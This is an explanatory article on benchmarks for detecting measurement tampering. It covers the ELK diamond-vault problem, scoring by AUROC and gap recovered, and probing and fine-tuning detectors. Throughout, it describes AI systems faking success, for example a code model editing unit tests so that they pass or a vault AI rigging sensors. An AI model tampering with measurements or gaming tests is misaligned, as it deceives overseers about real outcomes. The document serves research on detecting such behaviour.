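# Simple baselines and specialised techniques for detecting measurement tampering, and how to tell when a benchmark is too easy

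## What tampering detection is and how it is scored

Measurement tampering detection is the AI safety problem of recognising when an AI system has made several measurements of an outcome indicate success although the outcome did not occur. A detector is a program that examines what the system did and estimates whether the success was genuine. Researchers have built datasets to compare simple baselines, which assume nothing about how tampering works, with specialised techniques, which assume some structure in the tampering or in a model's internal computation. On several of these datasets, a simple baseline did as well as the specialised techniques or better. This could mean that the specialised techniques are useless, or that the dataset was so easy that any sensible detector would do well on it and the comparison could not have shown a difference. Deciding between these explanations requires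 knowing how researchers build such a dataset and score detectors on it.

Suppose a company trains a language model to write code. Nobody has time to read every program, so the company rewards the model whenever its code passes unit tests, which are short checks that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The model can earn the reward by solving the task or by editing the test file so that every test passes whatever the function does. The company sees the same test results either way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a similar example and presents four text datasets built to study it. The paper reserves the term "measurement tampering" for cases where the measurements are robust enough that they could not all be wrong together by chance, so a single unreliable test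 does not qualify.

### The diamond in the vault

The problem goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera will record if the system carries them out. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for actions that they will judge favourably. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search may well find one that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture, and people would approve it.

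Christiano and colleagues wrote that cameras watching one another are harder to fool, but that a sufficiently sophisticated plan might still fool them all. They also disliked a situation in which the owner keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI. Their starting point was that a predictor that correctly forecasts a doctored video must somehow represent the doctoring. One could then train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

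The first strategy they considered for training the reporter is to use only easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. They found this plausible at first, but worried that two quite different reporters would fit the easy cases equally well. One is a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and the other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe on seeing the video. The two give identical answers where people are right, so nothing in the training data favours either. If people sometimes label an easy case wrongly, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistake. On a hard case with a doctored video, only the direct translator reports the theft.

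The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) makes a more specific proposal. It proposes collecting cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, then looking for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. The test for a new case is whether the diamond appears on camera for the same, normal reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the normal explanation, that a stable object keeps reflecting light into the lens, no longer applies. More generally, mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs on which a model produces its output for unusual internal reasons.

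Mark Xu, who worked on both proposals, explained the contrast with ordinary anomaly detection in an interview with Daniel Filan. Even without knowing what a bad widget looks like, a factory can measure every widget and discard those far from the average. This fails when no instrument can detect the harm, and Xu's extreme case is an AI system that has fooled every sensor people ever made. One can still check whether the system reasons as it did on cases known to be good. Filan objected that harmless novelty may also change the reasoning, and Xu acknowledged that this could cause false alarms, since a system that had only seen dates before 2023 would look anomalous in 2024. Tampering detectors face the same difficulty, since genuine successes on hard tasks also look different from successes on easy ones.

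The Alignment Research Center expected some toy versions of the vault to be fairly easy, including a grid world in which a robot can push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras. On such problems there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator, so simply training a classifier should work. The Center still wanted researchers to solve them by mechanistic anomaly detection, because it thought such a solution would probably carry over to harder cases. If the Center is right, we should expect even a good specialised technique to tie with a simple baseline on a toy dataset.

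### Trusted and untrusted examples

Roger and colleagues turned the vault problem into one that researchers can run experiments on. Each example in their datasets has a text input x, several yes-or-no measurements m₁ to mₖ, and a single yes-or-no ground truth y for whether the outcome occurred. In the coding case, x would be the record of the model's edits, the measurements would be the test results, and y would be whether the function really works.

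The examples come in two sets. The trusted set holds easy examples on which every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set is wider and harder, and some of its measurements may have been tampered with. Roger and colleagues had in mind a model that first learns to imitate human demonstrations, while people still understand its behaviour and can rule out tampering. The model then learns by trial and error to earn higher rewards, and its behaviour may become hard to understand. An untrusted example can be one of the following kinds.

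| Measurements | Did the outcome occur? | Name |
|---|---|---|
| All report success | Yes | Real positive |
| All report success | No | Fake positive |
| Some report success, some failure | Almost always no | Inconsistent example |
| All report failure | Almost always no | Complete negative |

These names describe the example, not a detector's verdict on it, so Roger and colleagues avoided the statistical terms "true positive" and "false positive".

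Whoever builds a detector may use the inputs, the measurements and the knowledge of which set each example belongs to. They may also use a measurement predictor, a language model that Roger and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) to predict the measurements for a given input. It corresponds to the predictor in the vault example. The truth about the untrusted set is withheld during the detector's training and used only for evaluation. Roger and colleagues arranged the discrepancies in these datasets themselves, so the tampering did not come from an AI system with a motive to deceive. They describe the datasets as toy versions of the real thing.

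Detecting tampering would be much easier if the detector could learn from labelled fake positives. Roger and colleagues withheld them for two reasons. Establishing that all the measurements are wrong requires a further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and they wanted techniques that would still work when tampering corrupts that measurement too. People may also be unable to construct convincing fake positives in situations they understand well enough to be sure of the truth. Both reasons apply less to examples in which only some of the measurements are wrong, but the trusted set excludes those too, mostly for simplicity.

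Because of this restriction, the labelled data no longer determine what the detector should learn. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that the concepts "the outcome occurred" and "all measurements report success" have a correlation of exactly 1 on the trusted set and a lower correlation on the untrusted set. A classifier that follows either concept therefore makes no errors in training. Most earlier work on misleading correlations could give extra weight to a few labelled exceptions, such as a husky photographed without snow, but the trusted set has no such exceptions. So the success of ordinary fine-tuning on the trusted set depends partly on the dataset, because the truth must be the more natural concept for that model to learn from those examples. Roger and colleagues accordingly expected this baseline to work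 where the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurements and the untrusted examples are not too different from the trusted ones.

### Real vs Fake AUROC

Roger and colleagues score detectors by the Real vs Fake AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each example a number, higher when it rates the success as more likely to be genuine. The Real vs Fake AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen fake positive.

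Suppose a detector scores three real positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three fake positives at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The real positive at 0.9 scores higher than all three fakes, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than every fake except the one at 0.8. The real positive scores higher in seven of the nine possible real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

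The AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so it can be calculated without choosing a threshold below which to reject an example, but using the detector in practice requires one. A threshold of 0.5 in the example would reject one real positive and let one fake through. Roger and colleagues suggested setting the threshold without labels by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the numbers of all the positives and treating the lower curve as the fakes. The AUROC also takes no account of how rare fakes are, so a detector that scores well on a benchmark may still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If the numbers in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 can reject nine in ten fakes while also rejecting one in ten real positives. If only one positive in a hundred is fake, that detector rejects 9 fakes and 99 real positives out of every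 1,000 positives.

A score of 1 means that every real positive outranks every fake, and 0.5 is chance. A detector that has only learned to recognise when all measurements report success scores 0.5, because every example it has to rank fits that description. A score well below 0.5 means that the detector has found something that separates the two groups but tends to rank the fakes higher. Some detectors trained on the trusted set scored in this range on one of the datasets, and Roger and colleagues inferred that a feature distinguishing real from fake ran opposite to the natural generalisation from the trusted examples. Reversing the order would turn a score of 0.2 into 0.8, but nobody would know to do this without labels.

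Roger and colleagues appealed to incentives to justify leaving out examples on which any measurement reports failure. A system that earns its reward through the measurements has reason to make them positive, so the dangerous error is to accept code that passes its tests but does not work. Giving a low reward to working code that looks broken does less harm, and it encourages the system to write code that both works and looks as if it does. Including these examples would also inflate the score. Suppose we add three complete negatives to the six examples above and ask a detector to rank the three working programs above the six broken ones. A detector that only repeats the test results wins all nine pairs against the complete negatives and ties all nine against the fakes, so it scores 13.5 out of 18, or 0.75, without detecting any tampering.

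### Ceiling, headroom and gap recovered

A score of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what score was achievable. Researchers estimate this ceiling by training a detector on the true labels for the untrusted set, which they have but withhold from the techniques being tested. Roger and colleagues did this in two ways. They fine-tuned the whole network on the true labels, which gives a loose upper bound because the network may learn things during this training that it did not represent before. They also left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input). This second ceiling may be too low because a probe finds only what a linear classifier can extract. They reported both ceilings and said it is unclear which is the realistic bound.

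The headroom of a dataset is the ceiling minus the score of the best simple baseline. The gap recovered is the share of that headroom which a technique gains:

gap recovered = (technique − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The formula has the same form as one used in research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues, who called it "performance gap recovered" in 2023. In their setting, the baseline is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on true labels. A value of 0 means the technique does no better than the baseline, and a value of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

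For example, the best simple baseline on a dataset might score 0.70 and a specialised technique 0.86, with a ceiling of 0.99. The headroom is then 0.29, the technique gains 0.16, and the gap recovered is 0.16/0.29, or 55%. If the technique's true score were 0.01 lower or higher, the gap recovered would still be between 52% and 59%. If the technique had also scored 0.70, that would have been a real failure, because there was ample room to improve on the baseline.

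If the baseline instead scores 0.97 and the ceiling stays at 0.99, the headroom is only 0.02. A technique that scores 0.98 has recovered half of it, so an error of 0.01 in a single score shifts the result by 50 percentage points. Errors of that size are ordinary. The AUROCs that Roger and colleagues report for their measurement predictors have margins of 0.01 to 0.02. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a technique from such a dataset, whatever the result. This dataset is too easy, but the headroom can also be small because a dataset is too hard for the model. With a baseline of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.62, for example, even true labels barely help.

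*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the gap-recovered measure invalid when the baseline beats the ceiling, and reports such a case. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the weak model had an accuracy of 0.894 and the supposed ceiling was 0.891. A technique that improved on the weak model and reached 0.900 would have "recovered" minus 200% of the gap. Readers should therefore interpret the gap recovered only alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

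### An objection to the setting

One objection is that measurement tampering is neither a distinct problem nor one worth having datasets for. Specification gaming is the broader practice of satisfying the letter of a reward while defeating its purpose. Reward tampering means corrupting the reward signal so that it is high although the reward as written would be low. Roger and colleagues concede that measurement tampering can be either, depending on how one writes the reward down. Doctoring a camera is specification gaming if the reward is for the appearance of a diamond in the vault, but reward tampering if the reward is for a diamond actually being there. According to the objection, only the demand for robust and redundant measurements then sets measurement tampering apart, and nobody can construct such measurements for most of the important tasks people will want from powerful AI systems.

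Roger and colleagues argue that measurements need to be reliable only when nobody tampers with them, which is a weaker requirement than it sounds. If an AI system runs a power plant, the most worrying failures are mostly concrete and appear quickly, such as reselling bought electricity instead of generating any, or hacking the meters. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover long-term consequences, outcomes that are unclear to people, or anything too costly to measure redundantly. It also might not cover AI safety research, their own example, because people may be unable to recognise good intermediate work. The two sides therefore disagree less about the principle than about how much valuable work resembles running a power plant. A dataset can't settle that disagreement.

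Roger and colleagues also argue that detecting tampering may be tractable, though they call their optimism on this point speculative. Failed tampering may leave evidence behind. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, for example, the footage disagrees. And when measurements agree because of tampering, they agree for a different reason than they do on trusted examples. These regularities make the setting attractive because a technique can look for them, whereas an arbitrary hidden fact would offer none. They are also why the loose definition matters for the scores. A function that mishandles negative numbers will pass every test that uses only positive ones, even though no one has interfered with anything. A dataset of such cases still has fake positives and a Real vs Fake AUROC, but it contains no traces of failed tampering for a technique to detect.

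## The simple baselines and the specialised techniques

A small example shows how each detector works. A vault is supposed to contain a diamond, and its three sensors are a shine meter, a hardness meter and an inventory of its contents. In each run, a protector and a robber act on the vault, and then each sensor reports whether it detects a diamond. The runs below simplify examples from Roger and colleagues' vault dataset.

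| Run | What happens | Shine | Hardness | Inventory | Diamond there? | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched vault | Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | Trusted |
| Plain theft | The robber takes the diamond | Fail | Fail | Fail | No | Trusted |
| Stolen glass | The protector adds shiny glass and the robber takes it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | Untrusted |
| Botched swap | The robber takes the diamond and leaves a hard rock | Fail | Pass | Fail | No | Untrusted |
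| Perfect swap | The same, but the protector has rigged the shine meter and the inventory | Pass | Pass | Pass | No | Untrusted |

A detector that reads descriptions of these runs should score the stolen glass, a real positive, above the perfect swap, a fake positive.

Every detector starts from a pretrained language model, which turns the text x into a list of activations z. A probe turns those into a probability, p = σ(w·z + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Roger and colleagues attached probes that give a probability for each measurement, p₁ to pₖ. Another probe at the end of the text gives p₀, the probability that all measurements report success.

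Training adjusts the weights to lower the binary cross-entropy loss, BCE(p, t), where p is the prediction and t is the target. The loss is −log p if t is 1 and −log(1 − p) if t is 0, so a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the target is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. In the formulas below, T is the trusted set and U is the untrusted set. T⁺ and U⁺ are the examples in each set for which all measurements indicate success, U⁻ is the rest of the untrusted set, and Uⁱ is the part of U⁻ where the measurements disagree.

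### The two baselines

The plainest baseline fine-tunes the model and a probe on the trusted set alone:

loss = average over T of BCE(p₀, all mᵢ = 1)

In the vault example, the target is 1 for the untouched vault and 0 for the plain theft. If the model separates them by whether the diamond is still there, it will give the perfect swap a low score. But it could also separate them by predicting the sensor readings, in which case the two untrusted positives, the perfect swap and the stolen glass, would get the same score. A cruder rule, whether the robber took something, also fits both trusted runs, but would wrongly give the stolen glass a low score. Roger and colleagues compare this baseline to fine-tuning the model on clean data, a standard defence against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model).

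The other baseline trains on everything, and the result is the measurement predictor:

loss = average over T and U of [BCE(p₀, all mᵢ = 1) + BCE(p₁, m₁) + … + BCE(pₖ, mₖ)]

The detector's score is p₀, the predictor's confidence that all sensors will pass. But the target for the perfect swap is also 1, so a flawless predictor would give both untrusted positives a score of 1, and the Real vs Fake AUROC would be 0.5. The baseline can only work if the predictor is less confident when there is tampering. For instance, rigging two sensors can go wrong in many ways, so the predictor might give the perfect swap 0.80 and the stolen glass 0.97. Its confidence therefore becomes less useful for detecting tampering as its predictions improve.

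An even simpler method is to ask a large language model whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that this would solve at least some of their datasets, and in two of them GPT-4's answer is the ground truth. They left prompting out because they expect it to fail in the cases that matter most, where a model can extract more from the raw data than people can. Nothing in the training text pairs "Is there a diamond?" with an answer that took superhuman understanding, so the model would probably answer as a person would. They instead fine-tuned smaller models, whose relevant knowledge comes partly from predicting measurements. This is a reasonable choice for studying the future problem, but it means their comparison omits a simple detector that might have beaten all the others on some of the data.

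### A new probe on the measurement predictor

It is hard to predict three different sensors without keeping track of the diamond. The predictor's activations may therefore contain a direction that corresponds to the diamond's presence, even though no training target ever mentioned it. The most direct way to find that direction is to freeze the predictor and train a new probe on the trusted set:

loss = average over T of BCE(σ(w·z + b), all mᵢ = 1)

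The targets are the same as in the trusted-set baseline, but training changes only w and b. The activations at this position contain a direction for "all sensors pass", because p₀ is computed from them. That direction already fits the trusted runs, so the new probe may end up the same as the old one. Roger and colleagues compare the method to retraining the last layer of a network on examples that lack a misleading correlation, but the trusted set contains no such examples.

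The specialised techniques try to get the missing information from two regularities that Roger and colleagues expect in tampering: failed attempts leave traces, and the measurements agree for a different reason than they do without tampering.

### Failed tampering leaves traces

If the protector guards the vault badly, the robber takes the diamond and every sensor reports the loss. If someone tries to fake the diamond's presence and does it badly, the sensors disagree, as in the botched swap. Roger and colleagues assume that any method of tampering would have had a reasonable chance of leaving evidence if carried out poorly. The assumption also has to hold inside the predictor, because the detector gets its information there. They say they are unsure whether the notion is fully coherent.

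Probing for evidence of tampering turns this assumption into labels for a linear probe on the frozen predictor:

loss = average over T and Uⁱ of BCE(σ(w·z + b), c), where c = 1 if all measurements agree and 0 if they do not

The untouched vault and the plain theft are both labelled 1, and the botched swap is labelled 0. Training leaves out all other untrusted runs. Because the plain theft is labelled 1, the probe can't succeed by recognising the diamond or that the sensors pass.

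Nor can it succeed by combining the predicted readings. Suppose the activations contained only the three predictions, each 0 or 1, and let f be the probe's score before σ. Because f is linear,

f(0, 1, 0) + f(1, 0, 1) = f(0, 0, 0) + f(1, 1, 1)

The labels require both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. So as long as the data contain both patterns of disagreement, the probe needs some other feature, such as a sign that someone is interfering with a sensor. If the perfect swap also has that sign, the probe will give it a low score, and the detector will have generalised from failed to successful tampering.

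The probe could use other features. The predictor might compute "the sensors disagree" to make its predictions, and this feature would be absent from the perfect swap. The probe might also only learn to tell hard runs from easy ones, because every example labelled 0 comes from the untrusted set and every example labelled 1 from the trusted set. Roger and colleagues tried adding untrusted runs on which every sensor fails, with the label 1. This worked about as well as the original on the vault data but not on their dataset of stories. Adding the untrusted positives, which puts the fakes under the wrong label, did not work. They also tried fine-tuning the whole predictor, which could pick up features that a linear probe misses, but the results got worse on two datasets.

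The assumption fails if sensors often disagree for reasons other than tampering, as they do in two of the four datasets, or if some kinds of tampering leave no evidence even when they fail. An honest success can also resemble tampering when an AI system protects the sensors from a saboteur and the diamond stays put, because a slightly worse defence would have produced inconsistent readings. And a system trained to earn rewards has a strong incentive to avoid visible inconsistencies, which would leave few examples in Uⁱ. Roger and colleagues suggest having people produce partial tampering by hand, or training a model to tamper in a safer environment.

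### Faked agreement has a different cause

In the stolen glass run, all three sensors pass because the diamond is in the vault. In the perfect swap, they pass for three separate reasons: a hard rock, a rigged meter and a rigged inventory. Roger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary robot that knows only how the predictor works on trusted runs. The robot examines how the predictor arrived at one reading and has to deduce the others. In the stolen glass run, it recognises the computation for "the diamond is there" and concludes that the other sensors will pass too. In the perfect swap, it doesn't recognise the computation, so it can't deduce the other readings.

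This works only if the predictor represents the diamond once, derives the separate readings from that representation, and does so the same way on untrusted runs. Even then, a difference in mechanism may be hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two qualitatively different mechanisms could be intractable to tell apart. If such cases arise, detecting tampering will require some further structure in the problem.

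Exclusion fine-tuning is the simplest attempt to use this assumption. It trains the model on individual measurements everywhere, but it never trains p₀ on untrusted runs in which all sensors pass:

loss = average over T and U⁻ of BCE(p₀, all mᵢ = 1) + average over T and U of [BCE(p₁, m₁) + … + BCE(pₖ, mₖ)]

This is the version the paper's appendix explains. The main text instead describes leaving out untrusted negatives, but this appears to be a mistake, since the formula for p₀ also leaves out the positives.

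Suppose the model first computes whether the diamond is there and whether someone has rigged a sensor, then combines the two to predict each reading. Ordinary training on the perfect swap teaches it that rigging can also make p₀ equal 1. Without that example, nothing trains p₀ to depend on rigging in this way, while the trusted runs still train it to depend on the diamond, so the score for the perfect swap should be low. If the model instead computes p₀ by checking whether all the individual predictions are positive, excluding the example changes nothing, because those predictions still account for the rigging.

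Roger and colleagues ran a check that casts doubt on this explanation. On the vault data, they trained only p₀, with the same exclusion, and dropped the individual measurements. The AUROC was 0.90, against 0.89 for the full technique, so the separate training on individual measurements, which was meant to keep the two computations apart, had no visible benefit.

Dirtiness probing relies on a vaguer version of the idea, that fake positives look stranger than real ones. It trains a linear probe on the frozen predictor to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives:

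loss = average over T⁺ and U⁺ of BCE(σ(w·z + b), s), where s = 1 for trusted examples and 0 for untrusted ones

The untouched vault gets the label 1, and both the stolen glass and the perfect swap get 0. The detector works only if the probe gives the perfect swap a higher probability of being untrusted than the stolen glass, but the labels give no reason to expect that ordering. A long, complicated run in which the diamond survives could easily look less like the trusted set than a short, neat swap. Roger and colleagues read the activations at the position where the model predicts p₀, hoping to measure strangeness relevant to the sensors, and suspected that this choice was important. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from the trusted average, also score strangeness but need no untrusted examples.

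### Erasing what the sensors report

Real and fake positives have the same sensor readings, so a detector gains nothing from knowing whether all sensors pass. Probing after concept erasure removes that information before training a probe on the trusted set. It first computes the difference d between the average activations of U⁺ and those of U⁻, scales it to length 1 to get n = d/‖d‖, and subtracts this component from every example:

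π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩ n

Here ⟨z, n⟩ is the amount of z that lies along n. The probe then trains on π(z) for trusted examples, with "all mᵢ = 1" as the target.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, helps explain why the average difference is the right direction to remove. It proves that if two classes have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict the class with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every example in a class with the class average can't raise a linear classifier's expected loss, and if the averages are equal, the classifier then gives every example the same output. The converse also holds. Roger and colleagues tried removing the direction of a trained classifier for "all sensors pass" instead of the average difference, and it did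 not work.

Suppose the activations have just two coordinates, one for "all sensors pass" and one for "the diamond is there". A real positive lies at (1, 1), a fake at (1, 0) and every negative at (0, 0). A probe that uses only the first coordinate fits the trusted runs perfectly but gives real positives and fakes the same score.

Now suppose that one untrusted positive in five is fake. The average of U⁺ is (1, 0.8), so d = (1, 0.8) and n is about (0.78, 0.62). The projection moves real positives, including the trusted ones, to (−0.10, 0.12) and fakes to (0.39, −0.49), while negatives stay at the origin. A probe that separates trusted positives from trusted negatives after the projection has to put real positives on one side of the origin, which leaves the fakes on the other.

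The example also shows that the technique should fail when fakes are rare. After the projection, real positives lie only 0.16 from the negatives. If one positive in fifty were fake, that distance would be about 0.01, too small to detect through ordinary noise. This fits Roger and colleagues' results on the vault data, where erasure outperformed the other probes when fakes were common relative to real positives. They write that the projection removes the information from both the trusted and the untrusted sets. But if it made the trusted averages equal too, the theorem implies that the final probe would have nothing to learn.

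He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the trade-off more precise in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a privacy study of how to remove a sensitive attribute from medical images' activations without spoiling an associated diagnosis. They proved that erasing one of two associated labels must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased label readable within groups that share the other label. In the vault, the erased label is "all sensors pass" and the label to preserve is "the diamond is there". After erasure, the real and fake positives together must have the same average as the negatives. Either all three groups have the same average, which leaves a linear probe no average difference to use, or the real and fake positives lie on opposite sides of the negatives. The technique works only in the second case, and only if the trusted runs show the probe which side is which. In their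 experiments on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute remained readable within groups for all four image models they tried.

### Two classifiers that disagree

A different approach accepts that the trusted set supports two concepts and tries to learn both. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains two classifiers that agree on trusted examples and disagree confidently on a chosen share of the untrusted ones. For tampering, call their outputs p_d, for the diamond, and p_s, for the sensors:

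loss = average over T of [BCE(p_d, all mᵢ = 1) + BCE(p_s, all mᵢ = 1)] + λ × average over the top k of U of [BCE(p_d, 0) + BCE(p_s, 1)]

The top k are the untrusted examples with the highest (1 − p_d) × p_s, the ones most likely to have passing sensors and no diamond according to the current classifiers. The number λ sets the weight of the disagreement, and k is the chosen share of the untrusted examples in each training batch.

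Early in training, p_d and p_s might be 0.90 and 0.95 for the stolen glass, 0.20 and 0.30 for the botched swap, and 0.60 and 0.90 for the perfect swap. The products (1 − p_d) × p_s are then 0.095, 0.24 and 0.36. If k is 1, training pushes the classifiers further apart only on the perfect swap, which has the highest product. This process turns a small initial difference into two distinct concepts, but it would also amplify a mistake if the stolen glass had the highest product. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may come to disagree about an unrelated feature as long as both still fit the trusted set.

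The loss uses no measurements from the untrusted set, so ACE does not depend on failed tampering leaving traces. However, the user has to choose the share k, and if it exceeds the true share of fakes, the loss forces the classifiers to disagree on runs where they should agree. Daniels and colleagues set k to 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. Someone who did not know the true share would have to estimate it. Daniels and colleagues propose raising k until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they used the true answers to choose the cut-off for "noticeably".

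ACE resembles DivDis, a method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) designed for the same kind of ambiguity. DivDis also trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data, but it penalises the mutual information between two classifiers' predictions on unlabelled data, which pushes those predictions towards statistical independence. A person then labels a few examples on which the classifiers disagree and keeps the classifier that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs, using training data in which waterbirds always appeared against water and land birds against land. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82%, compared with 36% for two classifiers trained without the penalty and selected in the same way.

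Independence is the wrong target for detecting tampering, because whether the sensors pass is correlated with whether the diamond is there. Suppose 40% of untrusted runs are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and the remaining 50% have neither a diamond nor a full set of passing sensors. The sensors then all pass in 50% of runs, and the diamond is there in 40%. Two independent classifiers with those rates would disagree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of runs, but the correct pair disagrees only on the 10% that are fake. The correct pair therefore does not minimise the DivDis penalty, as Daniels and colleagues proved in general for concepts that are not independent. DivDis in its usual form also needs a few true labels to choose between its classifiers, and these are unavailable in the tampering setting. ACE does not need them because its loss fixes the direction of disagreement. Whenever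 its two classifiers differ, the one that outputs "no" is the one for the diamond.

### Three meanings of "simple"

The line between baselines and specialised techniques is not sharp. Probing for evidence of tampering is only a linear probe with well-chosen labels. It has the same form as the new probe trained on the trusted set and reads the same activations from the same frozen model. Roger and colleagues describe that trusted-set probe among their probing-based techniques, while Daniels and colleagues count a probe trained on the trusted set as a baseline.

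"Simple" can mean that a detector makes few assumptions, takes little computation, or needs no access to activations, and these criteria often conflict.

| Detector | Main assumption about tampering or the model | What it trains | Reads activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the trusted set | None about tampering | Whole model | No |
| Predictor's confidence | None built in | Whole model | No |
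| New probe on the trusted set | The truth is linearly readable | Linear probe | Yes |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Failed and successful tampering share a trace | Linear probe | Yes |
| Dirtiness probing | Fakes look less like trusted successes | Linear probe | Yes |
| Probing after concept erasure | The truth survives the erasure | Linear probe | Yes |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | p₀ depends directly on the truth | Whole model | No |
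| ACE | Fakes make up at least a chosen share | Model with two classifiers | No |

Fine-tuning on the trusted set makes the fewest assumptions, but it updates every weight in the model. A linear probe takes very little computation once the predictor has been trained, but it requires access to the predictor's activations. Exclusion fine-tuning needs only the model's inputs and outputs during training, though it makes one of the most specific assumptions in the table. DivDis assumes nothing about sensors and, according to Lee and colleagues, requires roughly twice the computation of an ordinary training step.

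The first meaning separates simple baselines from specialised techniques here, because the dispute is over whether assumptions about tampering help. A fair test of those assumptions holds everything else constant. Probing for evidence of tampering differs from the new probe on the trusted set only in its examples and labels, so they must explain any improvement over that probe. If it beats fine-tuning on the trusted set, part of the improvement may come from the predictor, which has already been trained on thousands of untrusted examples that the baseline doesn't use.

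## Diamond in a vault and generated stories: datasets on which specialised techniques won

Two of the four datasets that Roger and colleagues built have both of the regularities that the specialised techniques look for. One consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault, and the other of stories about AI systems that have to earn money. Specialised techniques beat the simple baselines on both, and these are their best results on the original datasets. How strongly the results support the techniques depends on how the examples were made.

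### How the vault programs work

The vault is a Python list that initially contains one diamond object. Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates by hand for actions that a protector or robber might take. With the 29 easy templates, no sensor ever passes once the diamond is gone. The 76 hard ones include decoys, replacement vaults and changes to the sensors themselves. Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs use both kinds. Filling in the templates' blanks yields thousands of different actions. The generator also sometimes puts an action inside an "if" statement, rewrites a number as a sum, or comments the action out.

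The program ends by printing three lines, which serve as the measurements. The highest shine and the highest hardness in the vault should both be 5, as they are for a diamond, and the printed inventory should contain the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether the list still contains a diamond object.

The stolen glass run is a simple real positive because the protector adds the glass to the end of the list and the robber calls `pop()`, which removes the last item. One of the templates randomly puts glass at either the end or the front of the list. With the glass at the front, the same `pop()` would take the diamond, and the glass left behind would pass only the shine test. A detector therefore has to identify which object was last, as well as detect the glass and the theft.

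Three of the published templates can combine into a fake positive. The first swaps any object whose shine is 5 for the string "Diamond". This string has a shine of 3 and a hardness of 2, so on its own the swap fools only one of the three sensors, the inventory. The second template rewires the hardness meter to report 5 whenever the inventory contains the word "Diamond". The third adds glass with a shine of 5. If the protector rewires the meter, and the robber then swaps the diamond for the string and adds the glass, every sensor passes even though the diamond is gone.

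Roger and colleagues rebalanced the programs to get 5,000 trusted examples, half of them positive, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted examples are 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives, 7,000 complete negatives and 3,000 inconsistent examples spread evenly over the six possible patterns of disagreement. They made eight variants of the dataset, each leaving out a randomly chosen quarter of the hard templates. They scored the detectors on a validation set in which they raised the share of fake positives from 10% to 40%, because these matter most for the Real vs Fake AUROC.

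The validation set also excluded one kind of real positive, in which the diamond is still there but someone has rigged the shine meter, so the shine test would have passed either way. These cases made up half of the generated data and stayed in the training set. They were not scored because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would both remove the incentive to tamper. That is sensible as far as incentives go, but it makes the test easier. In the scored examples, faked sensor readings and missing diamonds nearly always occur together, so a detector can do very well without tracking the diamond at all. This probably helps probing for evidence of tampering in particular, because that technique looks for interference and would tend to give a lower score to a real positive that involved some.

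### The scores on the diamond data

Four techniques beat the simple baselines, which Roger and colleagues describe as much worse. With CodeGen 350M, a small language model trained on code, they report a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.93 for probing for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. They call the first two the best techniques on this dataset and write that probing after concept erasure had a higher average than exclusion fine-tuning, which would put its average between 0.89 and 0.91. These values are probably accurate to about 0.02, since Daniels and colleagues later cited the best technique's 2023 score as 0.95 rather than 0.93.

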